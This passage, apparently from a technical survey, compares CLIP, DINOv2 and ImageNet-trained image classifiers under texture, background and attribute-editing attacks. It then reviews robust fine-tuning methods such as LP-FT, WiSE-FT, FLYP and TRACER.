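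Real networks don't have a single texture weight. A cue-conflict image tests how a model responds to one ordinary texture, such as elephant skin. An attacker can search for the pattern with the largest effect, including patterns that resemble no natural material. A low average response to ordinary textures is therefore little evidence that the strongest response to any texture is also low, just as a low average error on random recolourings doesn't limit the error an attacker can find by searching.

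tAdv, the texture attack from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, is such a search. It represents texture by the way features occur together across an image. A pretrained VGG-19 network produces maps showing where it detects edges, spots and other patterns. For feature i in one layer and feature j in the next, tAdv calculates

G_ij = Σ_p f_i(p) · f_j(p),

where p runs over positions in the picture, after enlarging the smaller map to match the larger. G_ij is large if the two patterns tend to appear in the same places. Because the sum discards the positions themselves, G describes a surface without recording the shape of the object. tAdv changes the picture to minimise

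α · (difference between its G and the G of a texture source) + β · (classification loss for the attacker's chosen class).

The texture usually comes from the picture in the chosen class whose features are closest to those of the victim image. This gives more natural results than a random texture. In one example, a lighthouse takes on some of the texture of a nautilus shell, and the classifier labels it a nautilus. The search is short, with as few as 14 steps, because a longer one tends to make photographs look like artworks.

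With the standard settings, tAdv made ResNet-50 give the attacker's chosen answer on 97.99% of images, DenseNet-121 on 99.72% and VGG-19 on 99.50%. Images made for one of these networks fooled another only 20% to 35% of the time, so a test using only transferred images would have missed most of the vulnerability.

These results establish that ordinary ImageNet-trained networks are fragile, but they are weaker evidence that texture is the cause. tAdv edits pixels directly, with no limit on the size of the change, and part of its objective rewards a wrong answer, so some of the damage may come from pixel patterns that people wouldn't describe as texture. A fair test of shape bias would run tAdv on CLIP and an ImageNet-trained network with the same texture sources, then repeat the attack without the texture term to see how much the texture contributed.

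Wood, the ring-pattern attack in ImageNet-UA, comes closest to such a comparison. DINOv2 scored well above ConvNeXt-V2-huge on it, and this result favours pretraining. However, DINOv2's score has not been confirmed by a stronger search, and Wood lays a pattern over the whole picture instead of replacing the object's own surface.

For CLIP, there is a newer attack on surfaces. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) adds wrinkle-like distortions to photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and uses a genetic algorithm to choose their settings. Such an algorithm tests a set of candidates, keeps the most harmful and combines them to make new ones. The search ran separately for each of four CLIP-type models:

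| Model | Loss of zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 54 points |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 51 points |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 40 points |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 32 points |

Wrinkles bend edges as well as changing the surface, so the attack doesn't test texture alone. It does show that optimised, structured changes to how surfaces look can badly fool web-pretrained encoders. The largest of the four models lost the least, but the models also differ in training data and method. The results don't include an ImageNet-trained network, which might have lost as much or more.

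Galindo and Faria tested more directly what CLIP responds to. They started with random pixels in roughly the colours of a chosen class, then used PGD to raise CLIP's probability for that class. The loss fell from 3.5 to 0.00003, which means CLIP gave the class a probability of nearly 1. The resulting images looked like noise, whereas earlier researchers had obtained recognisable feathers, eyes and fur by applying the same procedure to networks trained to resist attacks.

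In a second experiment, they replaced a square of each photograph with its average colour and ran PGD to restore the correct answer. CLIP's loss fell from 3.8 to 0.0002, but the square contained only faint squiggles. The experiments are qualitative and cover only one CLIP model, but they show that patterns with no visible shape or familiar texture can control its answer almost completely. An attack like tAdv, which can set individual pixels, could exploit those patterns even if the model relies strongly on shape in a cue-conflict test.

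## Attribute and scene edits made with generative models

An attacker who edits images with a generator can't directly control individual pixels. The generator turns a sentence or a list of settings into something that resembles a photograph, which makes it harder to produce the invisible patterns that can change CLIP's answer. But the attacker can make changes that a colour mapping can't, such as replacing the background behind a fox or the material of its coat. Several benchmarks use such edits to compare pretrained and ImageNet-trained models, but very few search for the edit that does the most damage to each model.

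### How a diffusion model edits part of a picture

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. Training mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε in growing proportions,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The network sees x_t and estimates ε. Solving the equation for x₀ then gives a guess at the clean picture, and repeating this in small steps turns pure noise into a new image.

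An editor starts from a real photograph instead, adds noise only part of the way, and denoises it again. To protect the object, the editor needs a mask M that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. After every step, it combines two pictures with the same amount of noise:

x_{t−1} = M · (original object) + (1 − M) · (new background).

The fox's pixels come from the photograph each time, so the generator redraws only the surroundings and blends them in at the edge. The editor can also steer the result by scoring the current estimate of the clean image and shifting each step along the score's gradient, weighted by λ.

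### ImageNet-E

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes, making eleven versions of each, or 47,872 images in total. The background edits use a score that sums the strengths of all the spatial frequencies in the picture and is high for busy textures. Setting λ to 20 gives a busy background and −20 a plain one. Other versions swap backgrounds between photographs, shrink the animal until it fills 10%, 8% or 5% of the picture, enlarge it as far as it will fit, move it or rotate it. The eleventh version is a control with λ = 0, which adds noise and removes it without any deliberate change.

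The drops below are averages over the ten real edits:

| Model | Originals | Average drop | Relative drop | Drop in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 95.38% | 11.05 points | 11.6% | 0.83 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 80.01% | 19.06 points | 23.8% | 4.88 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 93.68% | 18.30 points | 19.5% | 2.17 points |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 92.69% | 15.72 points | 17.0% | 1.97 points |
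| CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | 72.38% | 20.77 points | 28.7% | 6.03 points |

(A second table in the same paper gives 19.21 and 17.86 points for the two CLIP ViT-B/16 models, which changes nothing.)

Zero-shot CLIP started with lower accuracy than ViT-B and lost more of it, so its relative drop is about twice as large. Less accurate models tend to lose more under any shift, however, so this comparison doesn't quite settle which model is more robust. The logit-scale calculation used earlier for natural shift, again with an illustrative slope of 1 and ViT-B on the curve, predicts that a model with zero-shot CLIP's clean accuracy would have about 51% accuracy after the edits. CLIP had 61%, so it did better than expected by this measure.

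The fine-tuned model is a better test because its clean accuracy is less than two points below ViT-B's. The same calculation predicts that it would keep 79%, but it kept 75%. It also lost more than the plain ResNet-50, despite starting a point higher. Low clean accuracy therefore can't explain the fine-tuned model's deficit. Pretraining may not be the cause either, because fine-tuning can reduce robustness.

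Some of CLIP's loss comes from the editor. Zero-shot CLIP lost nearly five points on the control images alone, presumably because the regenerated pictures carry faint artefacts. The relative drops from the control images, rather than from the originals, are 10.8% for ViT-B, 18.9% for zero-shot CLIP and 17.6% for fine-tuned CLIP. The gap between ViT-B and the two CLIP models is smaller on this measure, but both CLIP models still drop more.

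Li and colleagues took ViT-B from timm, a public library of pretrained models, and don't state its training data. The library's usual weights for that model were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so this baseline is as doubtful as the standard ViTs in RoZ. The problem doesn't affect the ResNet-50 pair or a ViT-B that, like ConvNeXt-V2, first learned to fill in hidden patches. The standard version of that ViT-B uses only ImageNet-1K, and its accuracy fell 9.05 points from 96.12%, a smaller drop than the supervised ViT-B's. On these edits, a model trained on 1.28 million photographs with a good recipe did better than CLIP with an encoder of the same size and 400 million image-text pairs.

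A larger encoder, a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes bigger input images, dropped only 8.47 points from 96.97%. Another comparison keeps the network fixed and varies the training data. Noisy Student training adds about 300 million unlabelled photographs, which an earlier network labels. This barely changed the average drop of the small EfficientNet-B0 (16.12 points without it, 16.07 with it), but reduced that of the much larger EfficientNet-B7 from 10.16 to 8.06. In this comparison, more data gave a modest benefit, and only to the larger network.

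### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

The edits in ImageNet-E are fixed in advance, except in one background setting. There, Li and colleagues replaced the busyness score with the classification loss of a separate ImageNet classifier, so that each step changed the background to make that classifier more likely to be wrong. All the models were then tested on the same pictures, which makes this a transfer attack.

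Optimising the background for misclassification did the most damage of any edit. ViT-B lost 28% of its correct answers, zero-shot CLIP 45% and fine-tuned CLIP 41%. The classifier used to guide the optimisation was trained on ImageNet, and attacks transfer best between similar models, so the setup should have favoured CLIP if anything. Some labels may be unreliable, because the edit preserves the animal's pixels but could add features of another animal to the background.

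Neither adversarial training nor training on Stylized ImageNet helped a ResNet-50. The adversarially trained network lost 18.99 points on average from 81.96% accuracy, and the one trained on Stylized ImageNet lost 16.98 from 91.57%, while the plain network lost 15.72 from 92.69%. Li and colleagues found that the stylised network sometimes attended to the right object but still misnamed it. For example, it labelled a small sea urchin an acorn. The two have similar outlines, and the network made little use of the texture that distinguishes them.

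The same network's resistance to texture depended on the pattern. On leopard-print backgrounds, it lost 28.83 points while the plain ResNet-50 lost 35.52, so learning to discount texture seems to have helped. But on checks, stripes and a pattern of Chinese trigrams, it lost around 40 points while the plain network lost under 30. Resistance to one pattern is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another, and an attacker can choose the pattern. The test did not include CLIP.

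### LANCE: editing through a caption

None of ImageNet-E's edits alters the animal's own colour or surface. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) goes further by editing photographs through their captions. A captioning model first describes the photograph. A language model, fine-tuned on about 600 examples, then rewrites one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (for example, changing a photo to a sculpture). A filter rejects rewrites that change the class name. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption.

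The method has to preserve the object without a mask. It first works backwards from the photograph to noise from which the generator would reproduce it, and tunes the generator's "empty caption" at each step until the reproduction is close. The generator's attention maps link each word to a region of the picture. The method reuses many of the original maps when generating the edited version, which keeps most of the layout in place.

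Prabhu and colleagues used 15 ImageNet classes that models often recognise from context, such as "dog sled", and ended with 781 edited images:

| Model | Originals | Edited | Drop | Relative drop | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 74.01% | 5.8 points | 7.3% | 2.9 points |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 79.00% | 6.4 points | 7.5% | 3.5 points |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 81.18% | 4.2 points | 5.0% | 3.6 points |
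| CLIP | 56.25% | 48.27% | 8.0 points | 14.2% | 2.6 points |

CLIP has the largest drop, but it is only two points larger than ResNet-50's. That difference could easily be chance, because with this few images the standard error of each drop is between two and three points. CLIP lost the least top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. Its extra errors may therefore be mostly confusions between close candidates.

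The appendix describes every baseline as trained with supervision on ImageNet-1K, which can't be true of CLIP and may not be true of ViT-B, whose weights also came from timm.

As a control, Prabhu and colleagues regenerated the photographs without changing the captions. No model's top-1 accuracy moved by more than 0.4 points, so the editor itself had little effect. They also asked 15 people about 50 edited images, and the original label remained plausible for 95% of them. The other 5% matters when the drops are only four to eight points. If ResNet-50 failed on every mislabelled image, its accuracy could fall by about four points, most of its drop. The same calculation gives just under three of CLIP's eight points, so bad labels could explain most of the other models' losses but not most of CLIP's.

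A more serious objection is that LANCE's background edits also alter the objects. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used LANCE to edit backgrounds, then hid the backgrounds and tested seven ImageNet-trained models on what remained. Average accuracy was 84.35% on the original objects and 71.57% on the edited ones, but the two would have been equal if the edits had changed only the background. The control with unchanged captions can't detect this distortion, because it appears only when the caption changes.

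Adjective edits are the nearest thing in LANCE to a colour or texture attack. They also have the most reliable labels, with 99% judged consistent. Prabhu and colleagues report no separate accuracy for them, but in a chart of changes in the models' confidence, background edits rank first and changes of medium second, so adjectives apparently mattered less. Still, one model became much less sure of a seat belt when its buckle turned from silver to gold. Colour edits can also be awkward to label. Prabhu and colleagues count a purple howler monkey as a failed edit because no howler monkey is purple, but the image would be valid in a test of colour robustness.

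The tested model doesn't affect which of these edits are made. LANCE samples rewrites at random and measures the average result, so it's an average-case test with unusually varied pictures.

### When CLIP helps to make the test

Comparisons like these are somewhat circular. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to convert prompts to embeddings, so CLIP's associations between words influence the images it generates. LANCE also uses CLIP to filter its output. It compares the directions in which the image and caption embeddings moved, then requires the new picture to match the new caption better than the old one.

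Filtering with CLIP could help or hurt CLIP when it is tested on the remaining pictures. The filter discards pictures that CLIP can't match to their captions, and CLIP would probably have failed on those. But it also favours edits that noticeably move CLIP's embedding, and the same edits might barely change another network's features. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Malik and colleagues found signs that the generator gives CLIP models an advantage. When they redrew backgrounds with a prompt that named only the object's class, the average accuracy of seven CLIP models rose from 77.43% to 81.59%, while that of seven ImageNet-trained models fell from 97.71% to 94.70%. They suspect this is because the generator and CLIP share a text encoder. But a prompt that names the class may also add typical surroundings, or parts of the object, to the background. The ImageNet-trained models also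 had almost no room to improve, because they already classified the original photographs well.

*ImageNet-D*, a collection of generated objects with odd backgrounds, textures and materials, also suggests that generated images can be easier for CLIP than photographs. Before the collection was narrowed to hard cases, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified between 93.75% and 95.79% of the generated images correctly, compared with 74.64% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Objects in odd settings, such as a bench in a swimming pool, should be harder to classify than ordinary photographs, so the generator may produce objects in a way that suits CLIP, or may simply produce very typical ones.

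ImageNet-E is largely free of this confound because its generator takes no caption and uses frequency strengths or an ImageNet classifier for guidance. Fine-tuned CLIP also fell behind on ImageNet-E, so CLIP's role in the tools can't fully explain its weak results.

### Colourful, textured and adversarial backgrounds

The main experiment by Malik and colleagues combines a mask with a text prompt. One model outlines the object, another captions the photograph, and Stable Diffusion fills in everything outside the outline. Prompts such as "a vivid colorful background" or "distorted textures" give the plain versions. For the adversarial version, they treat the generator's intermediate picture z and the prompt's embedding e as adjustable numbers and solve

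maximise over z and e: the classification loss of F on the finished picture,

with 30 gradient steps per image. F is a ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. All the other models saw the same finished pictures.

The share of correct answers that each family lost, on average, was:

| Models | Colourful background | Textured background | Optimised on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ImageNet-trained | 13.3% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
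| Seven CLIP, zero-shot | 22.7% | 24.4% | 57.5% |
| Seven EVA-CLIP, zero-shot | 10.6% | 11.5% | 30.0% |
| Three DINOv2 | 8.8% | 9.4% | 28.6% |

EVA-CLIP is a later family with a more stable training method and, in most cases, much larger encoders. EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 did best in every column, the strongest result for pretraining in any of these editing studies. Encoder size doesn't fully explain this result, since DINOv2's ViT-B scored 71.62% on the adversarial backgrounds, while DeiT-B, a transformer of about the same size trained on ImageNet-1K, scored 34.81%.

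The original CLIP models lost a larger share of their accuracy than the ImageNet-trained models when the background was a plain colour or texture, but a smaller share when it was optimised against a ResNet-50. If CLIP were better at ignoring backgrounds, it should have lost a smaller share in both cases. A simpler explanation is that backgrounds optimised against a ResNet-50 transfer more easily to other ImageNet-trained networks than to CLIP. Leaving the ResNet-50 out of the average only lowers the ImageNet-trained models' loss from 77.8% to about 74.5%.

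DINOv2's adversarial result is weaker evidence for the same reason, since transferred images did far less damage than direct attacks in ImageNet-UA. Nobody knows how much damage 30 gradient steps aimed at DINOv2 would do. Its lead on the plain colours and textures doesn't depend on transfer, but those figures measure average-case robustness. Malik and colleagues also kept images that an ensemble of ImageNet-trained models classified correctly, sometimes perhaps by luck, which slightly exaggerates DINOv2's lead.

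Part of the zero-shot loss comes from the text rather than the image encoder. With the usual "a photo of a …" template, the largest EVA-CLIP model's accuracy fell from 95.84% to 88.33% on colourful backgrounds. When Malik and colleagues added the background to the template, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", accuracy recovered to 92.95%. The recovery shows that the encoder still had most of the information needed, though a defender wouldn't normally know which background to mention.

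Stylised training did not improve robustness here or on ImageNet-E. A DeiT-S trained on Stylized ImageNet lost about 30% of its correct answers on textured backgrounds, while the ordinary DeiT-S lost about 15%.

### Hard pictures made from scratch

*ImageNet-D* changes the object's own surface, which makes it closer to a texture attack than any background edit is. It was built by generating images that pair 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, then keeping only those on which four models all failed. People then checked that the object was still recognisable, or could at least be used as the thing its label named. The final set has 4,835 images, including 498 that vary texture and 573 that vary material.

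| Encoder | Texture, supervised | Texture, CLIP | Material, supervised | Material, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 13.65% | 21.29% | 13.44% | 25.83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 12.25% | 33.33% | 13.79% | 30.37% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.87% | 22.89% | 17.63% | 29.32% |

CLIP outperforms the other model in every pair, even though three of the four models used to select the images were CLIP models, which should have put it at a disadvantage. The generator's affinity with CLIP biases the results in CLIP's favour. The two biases may not cancel out, so the margins could be too large or too small.

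A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the advantage comes from exposure to objects with unusual surfaces, which agrees with the findings on sketches. A ResNet-18 scored 8.6% on the hard set. After ten more epochs with 111,098 easier generated pictures of such objects added to its training data, it scored 27.86%, higher than the overall 21.90% of CLIP ViT-B/16, a much larger network pretrained on web-scale data. Adding the same number of ordinary ImageNet photographs instead gave 10.4%.

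Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also helped on *ImageNet-D*, where a ConvNeXt pretrained on it beat one trained on ImageNet-1K alone on all three parts, most clearly on backgrounds. In ImageNet-UA, the same extra data barely changed the UA2 of a ConvNeXt-V2. The two networks aren't identical, but the contrast is what one would expect if more data improves accuracy on a fixed set of hard pictures but does little against a search for hard pictures.

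The vision-language models in the study scored much higher, up to about 73%, but they chose between only two labels, so guessing would give 50%. The wrong option was always the incorrect label that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. LLaVA, an early vision-language model that uses the same CLIP encoder, was correct on 40.53% of the texture images and 36.28% of the material images. These below-chance scores suggest that it inherited its encoder's errors. Later versions of LLaVA did better on both sets.

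### Searching over the attributes themselves

A true attribute attack would adjust the edit in response to the model under test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, built one with StyleGAN, an older kind of generator that draws a picture from a list of numbers s. The user names attributes in words, and CLIP helps to find a direction dᵢ in the generator's settings for each. The attacked picture is

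x′ = G(s + w₁d₁ + … + w_N d_N), with |wᵢ| ≤ ε,

so the attacker controls one number per attribute. Gradient descent adjusts these strengths to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Two penalties hold the search back, one for departing from the original picture's structure and one for changing the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect.

The method found weaknesses in ResNet-50 classifiers that people can understand. Shorter hair or a less joyful expression made a face more likely to be classified as old, and more dog-like pupils shifted the prediction for a cat towards "dog". The pupil edit also shows that an attack can be hard to distinguish from an edit that changes the correct label.

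The method is poorly suited to testing CLIP, because its second penalty uses CLIP to judge whether the true label has changed and steers the search away from images that change CLIP's answer. If CLIP were also the target, those are the images the attacker would want. The attack would tend to fail, and CLIP would look robust whether or not it was.

Diffusion models make the search more powerful but less stable. ACA and Instruct2Attack, both from 2023, optimise the latent code from which a diffusion model generates an image. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) starts from a written instruction instead of a source photograph. Because the instruction leaves so much open, the direction that fools the classifier can shift from one denoising step to the next. Its sampler steadies the attack by roughly predicting where the denoising is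 heading. The paper also uses the hierarchy of class labels to decide which answers count as errors, which is difficult when the only ground truth is a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and the classifier has over a hundred breeds to choose from.

Attacks of this kind could support an experiment on attributes comparable to the ImageNet-UA experiment on overlays and warps. It would use the same generator and the same allowed edits for CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, with a new search against each model. Human raters would have to judge the labels, because a check by CLIP would favour CLIP by rejecting edits that fool it.

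## Fine-tuning that tries to keep the pretrained model's robustness

Most of the CLIP results so far describe zero-shot models. Users who have labelled images often fine-tune the model instead, which means training it further on their own task. When that task is ImageNet, fine-tuning improves accuracy on ordinary photographs but often lowers it under natural shift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured both effects on CLIP ViT-B/16:

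| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 48.2% | 53.0% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 36.7% |

Accuracy improved only on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a close reproduction of the original ImageNet test set. Average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 58.1% to 53.8%. Effective robustness fell further, because a model with higher ImageNet accuracy should also do better on shifted sets.

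ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much robustness a model loses during fine-tuning. In one comparison, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy under distribution shift by as much as 8 points.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

The best-known explanation comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which analyses a two-layer linear model. A tiny version with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained layer computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a final layer multiplies this feature by v. The pretrained feature is ideal because v = 2 gives the correct output for every input. But x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning examples.

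Linear probing trains only the final layer, so it finds v = 2. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small gradient steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and the process ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Meanwhile b₂ stays at 1, because no example gives it a gradient. The fine-tuned model therefore computes

2x₁ + 1.25x₂,

which is perfect on the fine-tuning data and wrong wherever x₂ matters. If x₂ stood for something that shows up in sketches but rarely in photographs, the model would have become worse at sketches without any sign of it in the training loss.

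In real networks, fine-tuning also changes the features of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to name broad animal groups, then tested it on subtypes missing from the training set, such as polar bears after training on black bears and sloth bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar subtypes by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small.

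The theory also predicts when fine-tuning should do no harm, and these predictions matched the results better. With weaker pretrained features, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the unfamiliar animals (71% against 66%). It also did better on a test set that closely resembled CIFAR-10.

### Three remedies

LP-FT follows directly from the theory. It first fits the final layer with the encoder frozen (linear probing), then trains the whole model (full fine-tuning). In the example above, the second stage would start at v = 2 with no error left to correct, so b₁ would stay at 1. In the ResNet-50 experiment, LP-FT moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. Its average accuracy across ten natural shifts was 68.9%, compared with 59.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% for linear probing. On the original tasks, it averaged 85.7%, slightly above fine-tuning's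 85.1%.

Some of LP-FT's gain on ImageNet comes from a weak baseline. Kumar and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned CLIP scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R, while LP-FT scored 72.9% according to the comparison in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023). Their ordinary fine-tuning began with a random final layer. Wortsman and colleagues began with CLIP's text embeddings instead, and their fine-tuned model scored 65.6%.

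WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues propose, leaves the training alone and averages the weights afterwards:

w = (1 − a) · w_zero-shot + a · w_fine-tuned.

If a weight was 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after it, a = 0.4 sets it to 0.38. The same a applies to every weight in the network, and trying another value needs no new training. For CLIP ViT-B/16 the results were:

| a | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
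|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

Suppose a user will accept ImageNet accuracy up to one point below the best, which is 82.6%. The smallest value of a that keeps accuracy at or above 81.6% is 0.5 (0.45 gives 81.2%). Compared with a = 0.7, it loses 0.9 points on ImageNet and gains 2.4 under shift. Lowering a to 0.4 would lose another 1.2 points on ImageNet and gain only 0.5 more under shift. Wortsman and colleagues also recommend 0.5 when the user knows nothing about the shift to expect. But the best value depends on the shift. It is between 0.2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-R and 0.7 on ImageNetV2.

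It's a little surprising that this works, since averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a useless one. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high for every weighted average of the two. This is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging the weights then amounts to averaging the two models' class scores. The zero-shot model tends to be the more confident of the two on shifted images, so the averaged scores favour its answer more often there.

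The third method, FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), changes the loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, turn each ImageNet label into a short text such as "a photo of a small red fox" and continue CLIP's contrastive training on the resulting pairs, updating both encoders. They compared the methods on ViT-B/16, with and without WiSE-FT's averaging:

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted sets | ImageNet, averaged weights | Shifted sets, averaged weights |
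|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

FLYP is no better than LP-FT under shift until the weights are averaged. Nobody has a good explanation for why FLYP works. Its contrastive loss counts two pictures of foxes in one batch as a mismatch, and removing this apparent flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class medical task. Freezing the text encoder or switching to the ordinary classification loss also worsened results.

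### What later work has improved or disputed

Many newer methods add self-distillation, a penalty for departing from the outputs of a "teacher" model. If the teacher is the original CLIP, the penalty limits how well the new model learns the task. If the teacher is a running average of recent weights, it drifts towards the new model and the penalty loses its effect. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that averages weights from the whole training run, with extra emphasis on the beginning and end. On ViT-B/16, TRACER averaged 64.1% on the five shifted sets, compared with 59.9% for LP-FT, 59.5% for FLYP and 62.5% for CaRot, an earlier self-distillation method.

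The main comparison leaves out WiSE-FT, which had already reached 63.5% in 2021. TRACER's improvement over WiSE-FT is clearer when the two have similar ImageNet accuracy. TRACER scores 82.8% on ImageNet, while WiSE-FT at 82.6% averages only 60.6% under shift. Small leads in this literature call for some caution, though, because LP-FT's score on ImageNet-A differs by three points between two tables in the TRACER paper, twice TRACER's average lead over CaRot. With a ResNet-50 encoder, FLYP, CaRot and TRACER are within 0.03 points of each other.

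Other recent papers report gains from different changes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) trains only the image encoder and matches the leading methods on the ImageNet shifts. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a new penalty term during fine-tuning and improves on the standard recipe on ImageNet and all five shifted sets.

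Two re-tests are less encouraging about the older remedies. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) finds that most of the methods it compares beat ordinary fine-tuning under shift, but that none fully restores the pretrained model's accuracy across different encoders. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, re-ran several methods on the smaller ViT-B/32:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of V2, Sketch and R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet under pixel attack |
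|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.35% | 55.58% | 32.69% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 55.98% | 22.47% | 0.00% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20% | 56.06% | 32.60% | 0.00% |
| FLYP | 72.15% | 56.27% | 30.06% | 0.00% |

WiSE-FT and FLYP barely beat ordinary fine-tuning on the first three shifts, but they beat it by eight to ten points on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT's ImageNet score is oddly low, which suggests a small value of a or a weak fine-tuning run, so this re-test doesn't overturn the original results.

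### What this implies for semantic attacks

The original tests of LP-FT, WiSE-FT and FLYP measure accuracy on fixed sets of images. Wortsman and colleagues chose natural shifts because they considered them more representative of the world "when no active adversary is present". None of the three papers includes a search for harmful recolourings, textures or attribute edits. The tests of TRACER and those by Chopra and colleagues don't include one either.

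Kumar and colleagues do make one formal link to the worst case. In their linear model, the average squared error under shift equals the largest squared error over all inputs within a suitable bound. In the example above, if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the fine-tuned model's average squared error is 0.75², or about 0.56, which is also its largest squared error on any input of length 1 or less. So in a linear model, a method that lowers the average error also lowers the worst-case error, but the equality fails in deep networks.

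The last column of the re-test shows that failure for pixel changes. Chopra and colleagues ran APGD-CE, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, with an L∞ bound of 4/255, and all four models scored zero on ImageNet. WiSE-FT's weights were much closer to the pretrained ones than those from ordinary fine-tuning (a relative distance of 0.08 against 0.38), and its features moved less under natural shift. But zero-shot CLIP also scored zero, so staying close to its weights did not protect WiSE-FT from this attack.

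Recolouring could turn out differently, because the attacker has far fewer numbers to set and the model may classify some photographs correctly under every allowed change. If zero-shot CLIP resists some recolourings, a method that keeps the model close to CLIP might retain part of that resistance. This is a guess, and the best value of a for retaining it could be anywhere in the range. The differences between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models help WiSE-FT under natural shift, but they offer no obvious protection against a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients through the averaged network.

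A toy experiment in the TRACER paper tests reliance on colour more directly. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues pretrained a small model on grey handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on coloured ones, where 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 95% of those from 5 to 9 were blue. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 98.5% accuracy on the coloured task, but its accuracy on grey digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%, evidently because it had come to rely on colour. With self-distillation from a moving teacher, accuracy on grey digits hardly changed.

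That result measures whether the model can still read digits without colour. The distilled model also mastered the coloured task, so it may have learned the colour shortcut while keeping the old skill. A recoloured digit, such as a blue 3, would have been a better test of its resistance to recolouring.

Researchers could test WiSE-FT on photographs with little compute, using the fine-tuned CLIP that did poorly on ImageNet-E. They could average its weights with the zero-shot model's at several values of a, then run a new search over colours or backgrounds against each averaged model. If accuracy under attack were highest at an intermediate value of a, as accuracy under natural shift is, that would be some evidence that WiSE-FT helps against semantic attacks.

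### Fine-tuning on generated counterfactual images

The methods above try to protect what the model already knows. Another approach tries to remove a known weakness by training on pictures edited to change something irrelevant to the label. *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images* (Li, Togo and colleagues, 2024) creates such pictures with LANCE, the caption-editing method from the previous section. Each edited picture keeps its original label, so a dog sled on a deserted beach is still labelled "dog sled".

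The experiments used three networks trained on ImageNet-1K and measured top-5 accuracy on four classes that models often recognise from context: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt and ski. At first, the edits reduced accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on howler monkeys, for instance, fell from 82.67% on the original photographs to 40.39% on the edited ones.

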